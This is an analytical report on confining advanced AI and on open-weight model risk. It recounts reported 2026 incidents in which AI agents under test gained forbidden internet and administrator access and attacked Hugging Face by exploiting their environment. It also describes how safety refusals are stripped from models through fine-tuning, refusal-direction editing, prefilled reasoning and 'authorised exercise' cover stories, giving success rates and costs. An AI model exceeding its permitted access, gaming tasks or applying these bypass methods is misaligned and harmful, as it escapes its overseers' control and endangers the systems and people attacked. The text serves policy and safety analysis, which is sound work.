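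People can also settle particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of prediction with busy beavers, which are simple abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. When they wrote, the record holder with five working states ran for 47,176,870 steps, but about forty other machines remained unresolved, so nobody knew whether the record could be beaten. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved that it could not. The proof came 35 years after the record holder was discovered, which supports Alfonseca and colleagues' view that even tiny programs are hard to predict, but it did settle an important case of a problem that is undecidable in general.

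The authors accept that engineers can prove useful properties of restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that these methods will not extend to a superintelligence that takes in the state of the world. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will prove an AGI harmless. A developer could instead try to prove properties of the hardware that confines it, as in RAND's design for highly secure data centres. A one-way data link stays one-way however capable the AGI behind it is. The guarantee fails if the hardware does not behave as the proof assumes, and it does not cover what people do with the AGI's answers.

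Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *b* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*b* states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so an observer could in principle determine whether it halts. For one terabyte of memory, however, the number of states has about 2.4 trillion digits, so no one could carry out the check. Limiting the running time is more practical. An operator can find out what a program does in its first hour by running it in isolation for an hour, though an AGI might act differently in the second hour or when it receives different inputs.

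Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, but they state it too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The theorem concerns the function that a program computes, and many other properties, such as the program's length, are easy to determine. Harm also depends on what the computer is connected to, so a program that opens a dam's floodgates is harmless on a disconnected laptop.

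The theorem applies to ordinary software as much as to superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not start a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use their phones with confidence. It expresses doubt that superintelligence will be similarly safe in practice, but acknowledges that computability theory cannot settle the question. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what such a system might be able to do.

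### The disclosures of July and August 2026

According to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in July and August 2026 that AI agents under test had reached outside systems. None of the models was an AGI, but the cases are evidence of how confinement works in a busy laboratory.

The most serious known case is OpenAI's, which ended in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first obtained forbidden internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such access in late May. Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI paused its tests in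 early July to deal with a related fault, then resumed them. The managers responsible did not understand how much the agents had been doing.

OpenAI began stopping the runs involved on 19 July, 54 days after the first forbidden access. Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. Much of the damage there happened within 13 hours, so a response that took days to organise was far too slow. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The delay was largely a human failure, since the company had the warnings and did not act on them. Better procedures could correct that, but an AGI's developer would need them working before the first serious escape.

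There is no public evidence that any weights left OpenAI. According to an update to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026), the company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model that it holds mainly responsible. This secured OpenAI's own copy but could not rule out another. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the public evidence was consistent with the agents having copied out their own weights. Patel doubted that they had, because the consequences would already be obvious if they had.

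The lack of visible consequences is weak evidence that the weights were not copied out, since a copied file that nobody runs would have none. The timing is better evidence. According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a company research cluster only on 19 July, the day the company began to shut the tests down. Copying out weights over a fast connection takes only hours, but the cluster may not have held any, since OpenAI describes it as supporting virtual machines. Outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety group, did not examine what happened after the agents gained that access. The weights probably stayed where they were, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to confirm it.

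Experts disagree about whether the incident mainly reveals a badly built test or something about the models. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says OpenAI never truly sealed the environment, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf contrasts this with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect high-risk systems from the internet. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it applies to released models so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. One of its employees told Booth that the company did not, by default, monitor models under evaluation.

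Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI could not contain one at this level. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected the idea that the agent had "gone rogue". In Woodward's view, it cheated to do what OpenAI had asked.

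In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first treated the incident mainly as a security problem but later attributed it to models solving hard tasks with misaligned strategies, meaning ones that conflicted with their developers' intentions. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. In its recorded reasoning, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized".

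Both explanations can be true. Physically isolating the test would probably have prevented this attack, and a model with no tendency to cheat would not have attacked even with the connection open. Khlaaf's explanation is more hopeful for confining AGI, because engineers know how to isolate computers. But OpenAI left the connection open because the tests needed software, so the fault resulted from the trade-off between usefulness and isolation. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users.

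### Confinement by one developer and by thousands

Lampson observed that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes when a program runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program". This is the main reason that confining an AGI in one laboratory is little evidence that released copies will be confined. Whoever downloads or steals an AGI must confine it again, and may not want to.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people and companies run copies of an AGI and 99.9% of them confine it perfectly. Ten would not. The real share confining it would probably be far lower, because most users would have ordinary reasons to connect the system to the internet, such as repairing a customer's website or negotiating with a supplier. Many operators would therefore give up confinement without intending harm, and malicious operators would never try it.

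OpenAI could end its side of the July incident because it controlled the machines running the model and could lock away the weights. Nobody would have that power over a published model with the same abilities. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported a common estimate that open models were three to six months behind those that carried out the attack.

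A careful developer's box can still prevent the system from getting its own weights out, which is one of the losses Aguirre predicts. It also gives the developer a chance to discover dangerous behaviour before deciding whether to release anything. Once the developer sells access to the public, even a closed AGI is no longer confined in Lampson's sense, because its answers and actions reach everyone who uses it. The developer can still watch what it does and switch it off, provided it has not copied itself elsewhere.

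## How soon others reach the same capability

Even perfect security for a model's weights can't stop other companies from building a model with the same capabilities. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026, was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Within a month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained without Anthropic's weights, could do it too, in 2 of 10 runs against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

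Leading companies use similar chips and data, and they learn one another's methods from published papers and from researchers who change jobs. They can also train on the outputs of a rival's hosted model. Rivals that publish their weights matter most for containment, because anyone can then have the capability.

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Once the lag has passed, the public can download that ability, however well the first developer guards its own model's weights. A leak would bring that date forward by the time left in the lag. If the lag is six months, a leak on the first day would give the public access six months early, while a leak five months later would give access one month early. Guarding a single model's weights therefore delays public access by at most about the length of the lag. The delay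 can be somewhat longer if the developer had the model before announcing it, because researchers usually measure the lag from the closed model's release.

### Measurements of the lag

The most detailed measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed models on 70 short hacking tasks. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. Each task tested a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen tasks required only a technical background, 25 suited someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight required more. The models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5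 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in each attempt.

AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, which test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which Mythos Preview had completed. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI combined the two results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

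The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Claude run, although V4-Pro would not get as far. AISI rented the open models from other providers, so the real costs may differ.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not adapt its setup to get their best performance. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results, since it had few networks to test on and could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or planning ability. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI warns against extending the results to abilities other than hacking.

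The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined a wider range of abilities in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It used a statistical method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *δ* is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

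CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 15 benchmarks, using a formula that gives a model an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The estimated ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. A separate fit for hacking alone gave a lag of four months, the same as AISI's figure for short tasks. The method allows comparisons between models that took different benchmarks, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability.

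Lags on general benchmarks tend to be shorter. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

In October, Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, as Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This lag is longer than the one AISI found, but much of the difference comes from how the two groups count. AISI compares release dates, while Epoch AI counts back from its October measurement to when closed models were at the same level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3, between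 a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162). Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August, so comparing launch dates gives a lag of four to five months, or slightly more if the count runs to the release of the weights, which Z.AI delayed for safety testing. By Epoch AI's method, the lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model, then drops. Some of the scores also rest on only a few tests.

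### Short tests and long tasks

On public tests, GLM-5.2 had almost caught up with the best closed models. It answered 91.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 92.9% for Mythos Preview, and the two were within a point of each other on one set of competition mathematics. But on a private CAISI test that required rewriting a whole program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Z.AI had advertised GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's test.

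A model can score misleadingly well on a public test if the questions, or close copies, were in its training data. Public tests also stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the top. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to measure the gap between open and closed models with one fixed set. An open model may match closed models on last year's questions while closed models are improving at work those questions do not cover.

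Small differences between models on short tests can become large ones on long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98%, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. On a one-step question, they differ by one percentage point, which is within the margin of error of many benchmarks, so a researcher might conclude that the second model had caught up. On a 100-step task, the first succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100) and the second about 13%. Agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, which reduces this effect, but models also differ in how well they do so.

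According to a comment under the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, METR found that Moonshot's Kimi K2, from November 2025, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 58 minutes. This put it level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nine months older. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag on general tests was then only about three months. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, where the closed models did best.

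### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for a wide gap between open-weight and closed models. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the company published its weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software and its fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets attackers run any program they choose on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20.

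Kimi K3 also reached only step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the best US models, though it completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes call the results preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get from those models. On a general index that summer, Kimi K3 scored 60 points and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a gap that understated how far behind Kimi K3 was at building attacks.

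The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for why Kimi K3 lags in advanced hacking. If Moonshot trained the model partly on Claude's answers, it would have collected few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. Copying would have brought Kimi K3 close to Claude on standard tests without teaching it to hack at that level.

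Even if this is right, the filters did not hold open models back for long. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, in Z.AI's own tests, which also gave points for partial progress. Kimi K3 had scored 32.2% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 78.0%. Z.AI had fine-tuned GLM-5.2 further, rewarding success in a larger and more varied set of practice environments, and had not set out to improve the model's attacks so much. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the model built working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The July result, though fair for Kimi K3, was therefore a poor guide to what open models could do three months later.

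Commentators disagree about when open models matched Mythos Preview. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that they already had, which looks premature given Kimi K3's failures a month later. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks GLM-5.3 reached that level. On Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind, with 160 points against Mythos Preview's 165.

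In December AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new simulated networks with stronger security and found that it matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot had launched Kimi in October and published its weights in November, so the lag was four months to launch and five to the release of the weights. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is too small to mean anything. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Neither model broke into AISI's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had.

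AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held" since July. The July figures covered only the period before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a large jump in hacking ability. Open models have now made that jump too, after about the usual lag, and they did so in tests of long attacks rather than short questions.

### Distillation

To distil one model (the teacher) into another (the student), a company collects a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones, such as code that fails its tests, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For *N* examples, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

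loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(answer | prompt)

P is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer to that prompt. As the loss falls, the student's answers become more like the teacher's. Limits on how fast data can leave a company's network don't prevent this, because the company sells the answers.

Distillation has ordinary uses. Toner (2026) testified to a US Senate committee that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly use distillation in research. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest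 customer could easily exceed, so Anthropic would have had to spot patterns across accounts to detect the distillation.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers that hide their customers' identities, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a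 MiniMax product.

The six companies' replies to the advisory are hard to find. In 2025, DeepSeek denied an earlier accusation, telling the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that its R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. China's embassy called a similar claim by the White House "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

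Parts of the advisory are imprecise. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 on outputs it took between late 2024 and mid-2025. But their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after both DeepSeek models. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates still don't fit. These discrepancies do not refute the main allegation, which agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI had said separately.

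The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", which is more doubtful. A student model has to learn language and a great deal about the world from its own training before it can benefit from a teacher model's answers, and GLM-5.3's progress on ExploitBench appears to have come largely from practice. But even as a supplement, distillation can shorten the lag. The agencies advise American companies to share information about suspicious customers and to subtly change the answers they give them so that these are less useful for training. If a company used an AGI only internally, rivals would have no answers to copy and the lag would probably lengthen, though nobody has measured by how much.

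### The falling cost of reproduction

Rivals also catch up because training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that improved methods reduce the computation needed about sixfold a year. If a training run costs *C* today and methods improve by a factor *g* each year, the cost of matching it after *t* years is:

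cost after *t* years = *C* ÷ *g*^*t*

With *g* = 6, a run that costs $600 million today would cost $100 million after one year, about $17 million after two and under $3 million after three. A developer with $50 million to spend could afford it after about 17 months.

The example assumes that the sixfold rate continues, that the price of computing stays the same, and that followers learn the new methods, or find them independently, as soon as the leaders do. If laboratories kept those methods secret, costs would fall more slowly for everyone else. At a threefold rate, the same run would still cost about $67 million after two years. Some improvements may also help only at a scale too large for small developers. And the $600 million covers one successful training run, but not the salaries, data and failed experiments that came before it.

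Cheaper training only partly explains how a company with a much smaller budget can be four months behind. If training becomes six times cheaper each year, a $600 million training run still costs about $330 million after four months. The company must also be saving money in some other way, and distillation is an obvious candidate. The US agencies make this point about DeepSeek. They call its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took from American models. Over two or three years, falling costs matter more because they bring the same capability within reach of developers who could never afford to follow closely.

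Running a model is also getting cheaper. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Although many people cannot now afford to run a very large open-weight model, they may therefore be able to run a smaller model with a particular ability within about a year after the first closed model reaches it.

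### The lag for an AGI

These measurements come from a period in which several companies chose to publish weights and the leading developers sold access to most of what they built. Both practices could change with AGI. Its developer might keep it private and use it to speed up its own research, which would lengthen the lag, and controls on advanced chips could lengthen it further. Theft would nearly eliminate the lag. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's closed models in 2027, but a comparable forecast for AGI can't be based on measurement.

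The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays the same. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index, or 2 points a month. If closed models improved by 4 points a month and open ones stayed four months behind, the gap would be 16 points, twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A careful developer would then have a much stronger system than anything the public could download, but the public would still have its equal four months later. An ability would stay out of public hands for longer only if every developer capable of reproducing it withheld its weights, and the number of such developers grows each year as training gets cheaper.

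## Why safeguards trained into a model come off

Refusals trained into a model are easy to remove because safety training changes how the model responds far more than what it knows. The model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, and picks up chemistry, programming and much else in the process. The developer then shows it examples of the answers it should give, including refusals of harmful requests. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison has usually kept the chemistry, because it needs the same chemistry to answer a pharmacist. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that an attacker's fine-tuning therefore often just removes the refusal, without teaching the model anything harmful.

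A little training is enough to remove the safeguards because the model already answers most questions helpfully. The attacker only has to make it answer the requests it now refuses. The same kind of training that taught the model to refuse can do this, using examples of compliance instead of refusal.

### Small fine-tuning runs and a single direction

Several groups showed in 2023 that further training can remove or weaken a model's safeguards. Xianjun Yang and colleagues undid the safety training of open models with 100 examples and about an hour on one graphics processor. Simon Lermen and colleagues did the same to the largest Llama 2 chat model, with 70 billion parameters, for less than $200. Their altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests and did about as well as before on general tests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even training on harmless examples can weaken a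 model's refusals, though less severely. A company that adapts a model for customer service may therefore damage its safeguards accidentally.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues partly explained why refusals are so fragile. While a model processes text, its internal activity at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across those numbers, just as north-east is a fixed combination of north and east. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one direction on which refusal largely depended. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones, which shows that the direction causes refusals and does not merely accompany them.

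Someone who holds the weights can make this change permanent by editing them, without training the model on harmful answers. But refusal does not depend entirely on one direction. Kuo and colleagues found that an edited model still refused some harmful requests, even though its internal activity on them had come to resemble its activity on harmless requests.

### Attacks that need no training

Researchers have since tried to build models whose refusals survive fine-tuning. Two studies in 2026 tested such models against attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues compared an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model with two protected versions. They trained one to keep refusing after simulated attacks, and the other to lose its general abilities if an attacker fine-tuned it. They then edited each model to suppress refusal and counted how often it gave harmful answers to requests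 from public test sets.

| Version of the model | First test set, before and after editing | Second test set, before and after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% |
| Trained to break down under fine-tuning | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% |
| Trained against simulated attacks | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% |

These figures somewhat overstate an attacker's success. The researchers tried 96 variants of the edit on each request and counted a success if any variant worked. But an attacker who picked ten promising variants in advance would still have achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate found with all 96. It is less clear how well the more resistant version held up. On a third test set, the paper gives that version's rate of harmful answers after editing as 33% in one table and 77% in another, although both tables are supposed to report the same search.

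Kuo and colleagues also wrote the opening words of the model's answer for it, so that it continued from an apparent agreement to help. This had a much smaller effect, raising the ordinary model's rate on the first test set from 13% to 20%. They used the same short opening every time, and a more carefully chosen one might have raised the rate further.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested three other small models, including one whose developers had built safety into its original training. Combining hostile instructions with a prepared opening substantially increased harmful answers, as did suppressing the refusal direction. A safeguard that resists fine-tuning is of little use if an attacker can choose an easier method. The paper recommends that developers test a model against changes to its prompts, internal activity and weights before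 publishing it.

In a test by the Financial Times, guardrails came off in under ten minutes. That speed is plausible because the change is tiny compared with the original training, but we can infer little from it about how useful the altered model is for causing harm. The academic studies have a similar limitation. Kuo and colleagues had another model judge whether each answer was harmful, which measures willingness to help much better than whether the help would work.

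### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

A developer who expects outsiders to remove a model's refusals can remove them first and measure what the model can then do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating biological threats and could search the web. For hacking, it practised on security puzzles in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text.

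Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests, but this was not a substantial advance over what people could already download. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests, because it measures the model a determined attacker would end up with. OpenAI had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its results may overstate what they could do in 2025. The results are less reliable for later years, when attackers will have better methods and stronger models to generate training data. The test also covers only the fields its designers choose.

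A measurement of what attackers can get out of a released model can go out of date within months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, made by further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, two months after GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in building attacks, GLM-5.2 completed 29 within a two-hour limit and GLM-5.3 completed 105, according to *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on Hugging Face. A test of GLM-5.2 in June could have found everything attackers were then able to get out of it and still missed most of what further training would achieve by August. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but other companies and states do, and they could have started from the same published weights.

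Testing a model by deliberately fine-tuning it to be harmful also helps only with the decision whether to publish it. If a thief takes the weights, the developer may know from the test how dangerous they are, but can no longer keep them private.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August 2026 but held back its weights, saying the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". It wanted about two weeks to assess the model's safety and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, as saying he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed publishing weights for safety reasons. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

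Z.ai had built three layers of protection. It screened requests before they reached the model, checked the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and trained the model to refuse. According to the Securities Times report *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, Z.ai said at the launch that only the model's own training would still work once the weights were public. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company also acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model. The extra two weeks could therefore improve the only layer that would survive publication, but people with the weights could remove it.

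The licence adds little protection. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), it requires a security review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to others as a service. A small group that runs the model for itself needs no review, and a criminal would ignore the licence anyway.

Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blogger's account of Anthropic's later report on the model. The model's page at one point showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, but not everyone who downloads the model can run it. It has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, which must refer to a heavily compressed copy because it allows only about 2.3 bits per parameter. People who can't afford the hardware can rent it.

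### Anthropic's report and its critics

On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that Z.ai had released a model with strong hacking abilities "without meaningful safeguards". On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%.

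Vonk reports that Anthropic tested three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals, with 50 attempts at each in a simulated world. When the researchers told the model it was in an authorised security exercise, it complied 64% of the time. When they wrote the beginning of its reasoning, as though it had already decided to help, it complied 92% of the time, a far higher rate than Kuo and colleagues achieved with their fixed opening, though the models and tasks were different. After the researchers edited the weights, the model complied every time.

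The editing took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The original model had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the edited one refused between 2% and 12% and did no worse on science questions. However, science questions are a short test and could miss a small loss of ability that would matter over a long attack.

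Relative to model size, these costs are similar to those of 2023. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $3 per billion parameters on Llama 2. Anthropic spent about $6 per billion on GLM-5.3 and estimated a cost equivalent to $1.60 for an experienced team. The comparison is rough because the methods differed and the price of computing has changed, but it gives no sign that refusals have become much harder to remove. Removing them also costs far less than training the model. If GLM-5.3 had cost only $10 million to train, $4,400 would be 0.044% of that.

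According to Fasano and colleagues, none of the three methods worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can do with each company's product, but not quite of how well the companies trained their models to refuse. Anthropic's service does not let customers write the model's reasoning or edit its weights, so an outsider could try only the cover story. Claude resists the other two methods because Anthropic controls access, which would not stop a thief who had Claude's weights. The 64% result reflects most directly on Z.ai's training, because the cover story needs no access to the weights.

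Vonk, who generally favours models that people run themselves, accepts the main finding but objects to how Anthropic presented it. Anthropic sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and the report does not mention Z.ai's two-week delay. Vonk thinks Anthropic's concern can be both genuine and commercially convenient. The Securities Times correctly stressed that GLM-5.3 has safety mechanisms of its own. The model refused most openly harmful requests as Z.ai delivered it, so "without meaningful safeguards" is too strong a description of that version. The phrase is reasonable if it means that the safeguards would not meaningfully hinder someone willing to spend a few thousand dollars.

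The critics also have a point about the ranking. CAISI found GLM-5.3 clearly weaker than the best US models and about four months behind them on hacking. By its count, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, against 100% for the best US model. The two assessments are compatible because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while CAISI used the best US models at the time of its test. CAISI also took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks.

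Z.ai argued for publishing at the launch by saying that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software need the same tools as the partners of a few American companies. An open world "must also have an open shield", it wrote. It says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Refusals can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents after leading US models declined to help. Z.ai also has a commercial interest. It reported in September that 100 security companies had connected its models to their products.

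Some supporters of open models worry less about security than about concentrated power. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports Elizabeth Seger's view that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, was lead author of the 2023 paper that set out much of the case against publishing highly capable models. Preventing such a concentration is a serious reason to accept some risk from publication, but it does not make a model's refusals harder to remove.

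### How much an attacker gains

Removing a model's refusals may not matter much if the information it then gives is already in textbooks, or if it can't do the harmful task it is willing to try. Both arguments were strong when open models were mainly chatbots. Even in the summer of 2026, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat".

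Some models also refuse little to begin with. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, as Z.ai published it, would help an agent build software attacks. Removing the safeguards from such a model gives a hacker little extra help.

The argument that the model lacks the ability weakens as models improve, because an attacker needs both willingness and skill from the model:

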